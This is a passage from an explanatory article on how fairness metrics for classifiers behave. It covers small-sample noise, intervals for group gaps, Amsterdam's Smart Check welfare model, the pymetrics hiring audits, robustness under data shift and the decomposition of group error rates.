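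Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the variation in performance when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance coverage. They warn that the adjustment can hide a badly fitted model. In the loan example, it would remove the gap even if the lender could easily have learned to judge short records better.

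### Every possible confusion matrix

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how measures behave without choosing a dataset. A confusion matrix for two groups has eight counts, four for each group. They generated every set of eight counts that adds up to 56 people, 553,270,671 matrices in total. For each matrix, they calculated the gaps between the groups in accuracy, acceptance rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, and the share of refusals that are correct. They then looked at how often each value of a gap occurred as either the overall base rate or the protected group's share of the people varied from 1/28 to 27/28.

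They proposed eight desirable properties. The six measures fall into pairs that behave alike:

| Property | Accuracy, acceptance rate | True and false positive rate | Precision, correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of values at every base rate | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at every group share | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Always many different possible values | Yes | No | No |
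| Distribution symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same distribution if positives and negatives swap proportions | Yes | No | No |
| Same distribution if the two groups swap proportions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of a zero gap | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | Common if a group is tiny or the relevant class is rare | Common if a group is tiny |

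Changes in the base rate affect all six measures. For example, at a base rate of 1/28, the gap in true positive rates can only be zero or 100 points, if it is defined at all. Only two of the 56 people are truly positive, and there are ten ways to distribute them among the accepted and refused in the two groups. In six of these, both people belong to the same group, so the other group has no true positive rate and the gap is undefined. In two the gap is zero, and in the remaining two it is 100 points.

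To check this with real classifiers, Brzezinski and colleagues took subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult income data and compared men and women. In one series they varied the base rate from 1 to 99 percent and kept the numbers of men and women equal. In another they varied the share of women and kept the base rate at 50 percent. They split each subset at random 50 times, each time training six kinds of model, from naive Bayes to a small neural network, on two thirds of the people and testing them on the rest.

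The gaps in accuracy and acceptance rate were the most stable as the base rate changed. The gap in true positive rate became erratic when positives were rare, as did the gap in false positive rate when negatives were rare. The gaps in precision and correct refusals were even more erratic. The share of women made little difference to any of the measures. The researchers conclude that comparisons of accuracy and acceptance rate are the most reliable when one class is rare, and that precision should mainly be used for fairly balanced data.

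This seems to contradict Asiaee and Aryan, who found that gaps in error rates survive a change in base rates and acceptance gaps do not. But the two papers mean different things by stability. One is about the value a gap would have with unlimited data, and the other is largely about how far a small sample can stray from it. The table shows both for the loan classifier, if the lender tests it on 100 random people from each group and A's base rate stays at 50 percent. The noise is the standard deviation of the measured gap over repeated samples. All figures are in percentage points:

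| B's base rate | Acceptance gap: expected value | Acceptance gap: noise | True positive gap: expected value | True positive gap: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 20% | 21 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 6 | 0 | 19 |

As positives become rare, the acceptance gap changes, and the lender measures it about as precisely as before. The true positive gap stays at zero, but with a base rate of 5 percent the lender estimates it from about five people in B, so the estimate is noisy. More data would remove that noise but wouldn't stop the acceptance gap from changing with the base rate.

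Two features of the Adult experiment also favoured the acceptance gap. Men and women always had the same base rate, so the experiment never tested a shift in one group's base rate alone, which is the change that affects this gap most. The researchers also trained new models for each subset, so the classifiers changed along with the data. At a base rate of 1 percent, one of the six methods did no better than chance in any repetition, presumably because it labelled everyone negative, which makes the acceptance gap zero.

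The analysis of all matrices also treats every matrix as equally likely, which Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. If a group has ten truly positive people, a classifier that finds none of them counts as much as one that finds eight. They defend the choice by arguing that it needs few assumptions and that a classifier in use can go badly wrong for a while when conditions change. They also point out that using a total of only 56 people exaggerates how often gaps are zero or undefined.

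Some of their results don't need the assumption. The counts alone determine which values a gap can take and when it is undefined. The chance of a zero gap and the shapes of the distributions do depend on the assumption. These shapes also describe a collection of imaginary classifiers, so a measure can fail the test of immunity even if the score of any particular classifier would stay the same.

### Why equal groups look unequal

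Small samples make a score erratic and also push it upwards. A measure of spread can't be negative, so if the groups are truly equal, any chance difference between them counts as unfairness.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out the size of the error for the variance, which is the square of the spread. A group's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus noise. The standard error, the typical size of this noise, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for a group of n people with accuracy a. On average,

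measured variance = true variance + mean of the groups' squared standard errors

Suppose a classifier is exactly 80 percent accurate for each of ten groups, and the evaluator tests it on 50 people from each. Each standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 0.057. The true spread is zero, but the measured spread will average about 0.055. (This follows Lum and colleagues in dividing by K − 1, one less than the number of groups. Dividing by K gives 0.052.) The gap between the best and worst of the ten groups is inflated as well:

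| People per group | Average measured spread | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.055 | 17 points |
| 500 | 0.017 | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 2 points |

A perfectly fair classifier would thus score 0.055 on a small test, between the scores of 0.07 and 0.04 that Balayn and colleagues gave their two toxicity models. Noise probably accounts for less of those scores because their dataset was much larger, but some of their groups of annotators were tiny and they published no margins of error.

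The number of groups also affects the score. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups and tried six measures, including the generalized entropy index and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. All six were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compared 15 age groups and 40 languages could conclude that a model was less fair by language even if its true performance varied just as much across age groups. The developer might then retrain the model to fix a problem that didn't exist and make it less accurate for everyone.

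The formula also gives a way to correct the measured variance, which is to subtract the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, each estimated from the data. If the ten groups had a measured spread of 0.07, the variance would be 0.0049. Subtracting a mean squared standard error of about 0.0031 leaves 0.0018, so the corrected spread is about 0.04. The corrected variance is sometimes negative, and Lum and colleagues then set it to zero. This restores a little of the upward error because it raises the lowest estimates without lowering any others.

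A corrected score still needs an interval, a range of values that the data support. The usual general method for computing one is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws hundreds of new samples from the test cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the score for each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

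For measures of spread the plain bootstrap fails badly. The original test already contains noise, and resampling adds a second helping of about the same size. The correction therefore has to remove roughly twice as much variance from each bootstrap sample. Lum and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. The table gives the share of the 95 percent intervals that contained the true variance:

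| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, groups of equal size | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, groups of 10 to 90 people | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy from 10 to 90 percent, groups of equal size | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy from 10 to 90 percent, groups of 10 to 90 people | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the classifier was perfectly fair, the ordinary bootstrap reported unfairness every time.

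The correction can change a conclusion about real data. On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate varied between racial groups and between age groups. The doubly corrected intervals included zero for both race and age. This doesn't show that the model was fair. The oldest age group made up 0.1 percent of the test data, or about 15 people, which is too few to settle the question.

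### Intervals for a gap

For a gap between two groups, a simple formula is accurate enough when the groups are fairly large. If the rates are a and b, and they are shares of n_a and n_b people, the 95 percent interval is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n_a + b(1 − b)/n_b )

If the evaluator repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true gap. The loan example gives these intervals, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a higher rate in A:

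| | Gap | 95 percent interval | Distance from zero to the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 21 | 8 to 34 | 8 |
| Precision | 22 | 1 to 43 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 0 | −21 to 21 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0 | −11 to 11 | 0 |

The gaps in acceptance and precision are almost equal, but the evidence for the precision gap is much weaker because it rests on only 24 accepted people in B. The gap of zero in true positive rate is weak evidence of fairness because, with 20 good applicants in B, the data are compatible with a true gap of 20 points in either direction.

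The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier is right about all five people in a group, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the evaluator were certain. For single rates, Sutariya and Petersen instead use the Wilson interval, which runs from 57 to 100 percent in this case.

Ferrara and colleagues use a formula like the one above if the group and everybody else each include at least 30 people who were accepted and 30 who were refused. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, in which they start by treating all acceptance rates as equally plausible, update on the data, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the probability. The loan example would need the Bayesian method because the lender accepts only 24 people in B, but the interval is nearly the same, from 8 to 33 points.

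A group can be too small for any result to show that it is worse off. If a classifier refuses 90 percent of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, and a group of exactly 35 is enough only if the classifier refuses them all. If the classifier refuses half of people overall, a group of ten is enough if the classifier refuses at least nine of them.

On the COMPAS and Adult data, they compared their test with a fixed tolerance of 10 points over 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small group of defendants, the measured gap exceeded the tolerance in about half the splits, while the test found too little evidence in all of them. For one large group in the Adult data, the gap was within the tolerance but was clearly not due to chance. For another group, the result of their test also changed with the split.

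Ferrara and colleagues present this as a way to avoid arbitrary tolerances, because they count any gap that chance can't explain as a violation. But with half a million people in each group, a gap of a fifth of a percentage point would usually count as one, and few people would consider it a serious injustice. The interval is more useful than the yes-or-no result. If the lender tolerates 5 points, the acceptance gap of 8 to 34 is too large, but the true positive gap of −21 to 21 may or may not be.

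*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score by counting only the distance from zero to the interval's nearer end, as in the last column of the table. A gap that could be due to chance scores zero, so small groups no longer inflate the total. The score still depends on sample size, but in the opposite direction, because real unfairness to a small group may not register. With five relevant cases in a group, the standard error of its rate can be around 20 points, so a true gap of 15 points would usually score zero.

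All these intervals rely on the test cases being a random sample of the people the classifier will be used on. A lender that tests its classifier on a million applicants during a boom will get a very narrow interval, but that interval may not contain the gap among applicants in a recession.

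## Fairness results that changed when the data changed

Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model it built to screen welfare applications. Until then, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped a model would send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of the applications with serious mistakes. It also wanted to avoid bias and, unusually, tested for it before the model could affect anyone. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by journalists who analysed both systems.

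### Smart Check before the pilot

The model scored each application's risk using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The people investigated in the past are an unrepresentative sample of welfare recipients, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. More than half of them had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of all welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of interpretation.

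The city chose to measure bias by the false positive share, which, unlike the false positive rate, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group. It reasoned that an investigation without good cause harms the person investigated, so the same share of each group should bear that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate (1 minus precision), which is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because it thought this metric measured the model's efficiency and missed its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

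These are the original model's results on the four metrics that Lighthouse Reports compared. A positive label here means that the model flagged the application:

| | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
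| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three metrics show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth shows bias against Dutch ones.

The figures also imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others, and this difference exposes a weakness in the city's metric. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of each group, the false positive shares would have been equal. But only 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants gave no reason for an investigation, and the model would have flagged 34 percent of them, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who gave no reason.

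The metric does have a practical advantage, since it requires true labels only for the people the model flagged, which were the cases the city could check. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

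The city then retrained the model with different weights on past cases. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else among the investigation-worthy cases, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model learned between a non-Western background and the label, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal.

Other gaps widened. The difference in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect from the conflict between metrics. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference grew too. The city hadn't noticed this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

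### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on new applications, nearly 1,600 of them. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August. The city's own entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.) The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, with the caseworkers' record for comparison:

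| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

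Lighthouse Reports traces the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half the cases were positive, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting can't be the whole reason, because it had left the difference between men and women almost unchanged. The model was the same before and during the pilot, so the reversal by sex must have come from different applicants, different judgements about who deserved investigation, or chance.

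Chance could account for a good part of the gap between women and men in the pilot. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would be 24.4 percent, a gap of 4.4 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 8.5. If the model had wrongly flagged only 10 percent of the men, the interval would include zero.

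The analysis has other limits. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. The city could in principle have altered the figures, though the journalists saw no sign of this. They were more concerned that the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data. The results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the model treated women with a migration background, for example. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that reweighting might leave such a group worse off.

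The city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still contains the city's statement, based on tests from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Hiring models that pass only when pooled

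In Amsterdam, the score changed when the city tested the model on new people. A score can also change when an evaluator divides the same data differently.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants by how they play online games. Each model learns to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

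The researchers applied the 80 percent rule described earlier, also called the four-fifths rule. A position shows adverse impact if the impact ratio, a group's selection rate as a share of the highest group's, is below 0.8 and the difference is also too large to put down to chance. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, with p the selection rate of both groups together, the test is

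z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

and the difference counts if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. With 30 applicants in each group, z is 1.5 and the position passes. With 100 in each, z is 2.8 and it fails.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

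| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. The 10.6 percent represents 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. These were popular and received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs as often as they recommended the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this stage.

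Pooling can hide such differences in three ways. In each row of this example, at least one position fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures pass:

| | Position 1: white, Black | Position 2: white, Black | Pooled: white, Black | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite gaps cancel | 60 of 100, 40 of 100 | 40 of 100, 60 of 100 | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |
| A large fair position dilutes an unfair one | 60 of 100, 30 of 100 | 540 of 900, 540 of 900 | 60%, 57% | 0.95 |
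| Groups apply for different jobs | 80 of 100, 108 of 180 | 40 of 100, 6 of 20 | 60%, 57% | 0.95 |

In the last row, both positions have a ratio of 0.75, so Black applicants do worse whichever one they apply for. The pooled rates are still close because most Black applicants chose the position with the higher recommendation rate.

In the pymetrics data, dilution clearly played a part, since most positions showed no adverse impact, but it probably wasn't the only cause. The 11,513 extra recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60 percent, above the white rate. So either Black applicants did comparatively well in some other positions, or they applied more often for jobs with high selection rates. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants.

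Bommasani and colleagues argue that the separate tests are the right ones, because American guidelines judge discrimination job by job. If a company's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, equal totals would be no defence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the official worked example appears to merge data from several employers. An auditor who followed it could miss the kind of difference this study found. A 2025 federal executive order called disparate-impact liability into question.

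The study also has gaps. About 62 percent of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers couldn't measure how good the applicants were, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The results would therefore justify an investigation, but they don't prove illegal discrimination. The researchers also don't know how each employer used the recommendations.

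Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it. In an earlier study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process had constrained all of them to avoid adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint on one set of people and fail to meet it on the people who apply for the job. This may have happened here, though Bommasani and colleagues didn't test it.

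### Tests on other places, years and datasets

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues tested how well fairness results transfer. They used US census surveys to build a separate dataset for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. They then trained a model on one state's data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested it in the other 49. The model's accuracy varied widely between states, as did the gap between racial groups in how often it predicted a high income, and either could rise or fall. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group to close the gap in the home state did not guarantee a small gap elsewhere.

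Results held up better over time. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap hardly changed. Models that the researchers adjusted for fairness in 2014 also kept their small gaps. But in Amsterdam, the result reversed within about two years. One likely reason is that the census surveys sampled the same country in the same way each year, while Amsterdam trained its model on people caseworkers already suspected and then used it on everyone who applied. Amsterdam's pilot was also far smaller than the surveys.

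Ding and colleagues found that results could depend on a single choice in building a dataset. The Adult data, which more than 300 papers on fairness had used by then, sort people by whether they earned over $50,000 in 1994. That year, 76 percent of all earners made less than that, compared with 88 percent of Black earners and 89 percent of women. A model can therefore be right about most people in these two groups by predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression was 85 percent accurate overall, 91 percent for Black people and 93 percent for women. When the researchers moved the cut-off to about $25,000, equalising the groups reduced accuracy considerably more. Findings from the Adult data, including many described in earlier sections, might therefore have been different if the dataset's creators had chosen another cut-off.

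In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for this kind of fragility. They began with a causal graph, a diagram of which facts about people influence which others. Data alone often can't determine the direction of every arrow. In the Adult data, for instance, the arrow between sex and occupation could point either way. The researchers generated artificial datasets from each version of the graph and searched for a pair of similar datasets on which a fairness method had different effects.

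A method that sets separate thresholds for each group was robust in only 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model type, and a method that tries to preserve calibration while equalising error rates was robust in only 2. With logistic regression on versions of the Adult data, the first method lowered the gap in true positive rates by 10 points on one version and raised it by 27 points on another. The researchers also shifted the base rate and tested four common ways of choosing a model's inputs, and the effects on fairness again varied a good deal.

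A search for failures shows that a method can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it will. The neighbouring datasets were also artificial, generated from fairly simple equations. The paper's printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of by the truly positive people. If the code does the same, a change in base rates would alter the score even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Still, the methods looked much more stable when the researchers tested them only on the original datasets, so a developer who tests a method on one dataset could easily overestimate how reliable it is. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating fairness as a "static property" and keep testing it.

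### A bound on the worst case

Auditors can't collect data from every population a classifier might be used on, but they can calculate the largest fairness gap in any population similar enough to the test data. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) does this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much people's recorded features would have to change to turn one dataset into another.

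In the simplest version, each person's features may change by up to a distance δ. Only people within δ of the decision boundary, the line between acceptance and refusal, can get a different label. The largest possible gap in favour of one group is the measured gap, plus the share of that group within δ below the boundary, plus the share of the other group within δ above it.

In the loan example, the true positive rate is 80 percent in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. Suppose that 3 of the 10 good applicants refused in A were within δ of acceptance, and 2 of the 16 accepted in B were within δ of refusal. In the worst case, all five decisions flip, so A's rate rises to 43 of 50, or 86 percent, and B's falls to 14 of 20, or 70 percent. The lender could then certify only that the gap in A's favour is at most 16 points for changes of this size. It would also calculate the largest possible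 gap in B's favour and report the larger of the two figures.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that with a large enough random sample, the worst-case figure will, with a chosen high probability, be at least as large as the true gap in the sampled population. To also cover other populations within a distance δ, the auditor uses a distance slightly larger than δ. The extra distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. They also prove a limit on how high the figure can be, so sampling alone won't make the bound far too high when the auditor has plenty of data.

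The guarantee doesn't cover a change in base rates. The method puts an infinite penalty on changing anyone's group or true label, so every population it considers has the same group sizes and base rates as the test data. The guarantee therefore couldn't have covered Amsterdam's move to ordinary applicants from a sample in which more than half the cases were positive. It suits problems such as a small drift in all borrowers' recorded incomes while the share who repay stays the same.

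The auditor must also choose δ and decide how a 1,000-euro difference in income compares with a one-year difference in age. The bound can be too loose to be useful for small groups. One simple version divides the share of all people who are near the boundary by the share who belong to the smaller of the two sets compared. If 1 percent of people are near the boundary and the smaller set is 5 percent of the data, this adds 20 percentage points to the measured gap.

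Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. Measured fairness varied a lot between samples, even with the same classifier. They then trained 10,000 classifiers on data from home loan applications and compared each worst-case figure with the gap in the full dataset. The worst-case figure was usually higher, as it should be. This supports the method as protection against an unlucky sample. It doesn't show how well the worst-case figure would hold in a different city or year, because the samples and the full dataset came from the same source.

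### Does fairness belong to the classifier or to its use?

People who buy or regulate classifiers would like to know whether a classifier is fair before it is used on anybody. They want a property that the classifier keeps wherever it is used. Balayn and colleagues had a similar aim in their third requirement.

Some faults remain when the data changes. If a lender's program subtracted ten points from the score of everyone in group B, regardless of their finances, people could object to it without knowing who was applying. Error rates can also stay the same across datasets, provided that only the base rates change.

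The opposing view is that fairness belongs to a classifier in a particular population, because the harm does. The number of people wrongly flagged in a group is

group size × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

and only the last of these describes the classifier's performance. The Smart Check figures show how much the rest can matter. Suppose that the original model kept the same error rates, but that 7 percent of each group were investigation-worthy. (The true share is unknown. Seven percent is how many people caseworkers flagged.)

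| | Data with base rates of 47% and 60%: Dutch, non-Dutch | Base rate of 7% in both groups: Dutch, non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26%, 44% | 26%, 44% |
| False positive share | 14%, 18% | 24%, 41% |
| False discovery rate | 40%, 33% | 89%, 91% |

The false positive share rises in both groups, and the gap between them grows from 4 to 17 percentage points. The false discovery rate goes from being higher for Dutch applicants to being slightly higher for non-Dutch applicants. Even a model with a false positive share of 13.7 percent for both groups in the first population would wrongly flag 24 percent of Dutch applicants and 32 percent of non-Dutch applicants in the second.

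The third requirement, that a measure be independent of the data, conflicts with the fourth, that it accept whichever metric the application needs. Under the fourth, Amsterdam can build its measure on the false positive share, since the city cared about how the burden of needless investigations fell on each group. But that burden depends on who applies, so a measure that stayed the same in every population would have to exclude the city's metric, along with acceptance rates, precision and the four-fifths rule.

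There is a good argument that Amsterdam should have used the false positive rate as its measure. An applicant with nothing to hide presumably cares about her own chance of a needless investigation, which is what this rate measures, and it is the same in both halves of the table. But a bank has to know what share of its loans will fail, and an employer's legal position depends on how many people from each group it selects for a given job, so neither can use the false positive rate instead. The rate also isn't fully portable, because it can change if the new applicants are harder to judge.

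The effects of a hiring model also depend on which other models are in use. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of them would get the same score at any other company that used it. Different models from the same vendor also tended to reject the same people. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent, a difference that testing one model in isolation could not have revealed.

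Tying fairness to a population doesn't have to let vendors blame every bad result on the customer's applicants. A vendor can publish each group's error rates and base rates and describe the people it tested, and a customer can use this information to predict the results for its own applicants. If the prediction fails, they can look for the reason. Amsterdam more or less followed this procedure, and its pilot exposed a problem that the earlier tests had missed.

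A local test requires enough data from the position itself. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions in the pymetrics study had enough to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. For the other 974, an employer has to rely on evidence from other jobs, which the study shows can be misleading.

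## What a measure can reveal about causes

When the bias of Amsterdam's welfare model reversed during the pilot, officials had scores for each group but no explanation. Balayn and colleagues' fifth requirement is that a measure should help people find an explanation. Their own method shows only where accuracy is low, but other researchers have looked for ways to find out why.

### Noise, bias and variance

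*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts. Suppose a lender trains its classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The best guess for an applicant is the label more likely to be right given their file, and the usual prediction is the label that most of these classifiers give.

- Noise is the error that remains when the classifier always makes the best guess. It arises because people with identical files differ in whether they repay.
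- Bias is the error that arises when the usual prediction differs from the best guess, for instance because the model is too simple for one group's pattern. The word has a technical meaning here and doesn't imply prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to the next.

If N, B and V are these three parts, then

error in a group = N + B + V

gap = | (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |

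With yes-or-no labels, N and V are weighted averages, and variance can reduce the error. If every classifier refused an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying, the error would be 0.80. If 30 percent of them accepted her, the error would fall to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.62, because unstable classifiers are sometimes right by luck.

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 12 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B:

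| | A | B | Part of the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 12% | 4 points | Record more informative facts about applicants |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 point | Try a more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 9% | 7 points | Collect more training cases, especially from B |
| Total error | 12% | 24% | 12 points | |

More training cases could remove at most 7 of the 12 points. If noise in B were 19 percent and variance 2 percent, the gap would be the same size, but more cases wouldn't narrow it.

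Chen, Johansson and Sontag also prove that when noise differs between groups, a classifier can have equal error rates on average only if it gets new information or makes avoidable mistakes. In the table, no classifier that uses the current files can get B's error below 12 percent. Closing the gap without new information therefore requires levelling down, by raising A's error to at least 12 percent.

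A developer can estimate variance by resampling the training data. Noise and bias are harder to separate, and no method is sure to find the noise without assumptions about the data. The researchers therefore rely on a learning curve. They train the model on larger and larger samples, record each group's error on cases kept out of training, and fit the formula

error = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases, α and β describe how the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the fitted curves are 0.10 + 1/√n for A and 0.12 + 4/√n for B:

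| Training cases in each group | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 32% | 17 points |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 22% | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 16% | 5 points |
| Unlimited | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

A lender with 1,600 cases per group could use these curves to decide whether collecting another 8,400 is worth the money. The value of δ is less reliable, because at ordinary sample sizes most of the change in the curve comes from the other term. δ also combines noise with any bias that more data can't remove, so a difference in δ doesn't show whether the lender needs new facts about each case or a new model.

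The researchers reached a different diagnosis for each of three datasets. On the Adult income data, the gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimate that with unlimited data this gap would be about 4 points and the gap in false positive rates about 8. The false positive gap was already about 8 points with the full dataset, so more of the same data probably wouldn't reduce it. One estimate put noise at 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women, but another method gave overlapping ranges for the two groups.

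To decide which new facts to collect, they looked for groups in which the gap between the model's error rates for women and men was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54 percent of high-earning women and 46 percent of high-earning men. They suggest that finer job categories for managers might help reduce the gap.

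The second dataset contained notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston, and the task was to predict who would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. More notes seemed unlikely to help all of these groups, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

The third task was to predict book ratings from the text of reviews. Only 18 percent of the reviews were of books by women, and the squared error was 0.36 for those and 0.22 for the rest. Here a shortage of data does seem to be the cause of the gap. When the researchers added reviews of women's books and held the number for men's books constant, the error for women's books fell. With equal numbers, it was far below the error for men's books.

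The method assumes the recorded labels are correct. If a lender's records wrongly mark good applicants in B as defaulters, training on more such records will only make the classifier repeat the error more reliably.

### Searching for the groups as well

An evaluator may not know in advance which groups to compare. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that looks for them. The method checks whether a model's errors change with each recorded characteristic, such as age, splits people into groups where the change is clearest, and repeats the search within each group. It then labels each difference as bias, variance or both. An essay-marking program that always marks non-native speakers too low is biased against them. One that marks some of them accurately and others arbitrarily has high variance.

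Bias and variance mean something different here, because Debelak examines a single finished model. Bias is the average of prediction minus truth, and variance is the spread of those differences, which includes noise. Debelak suggests that high variance often calls for more data, but collecting more won't help if the group is hard to predict from the available facts. A learning curve would help to check whether more data is likely to help.

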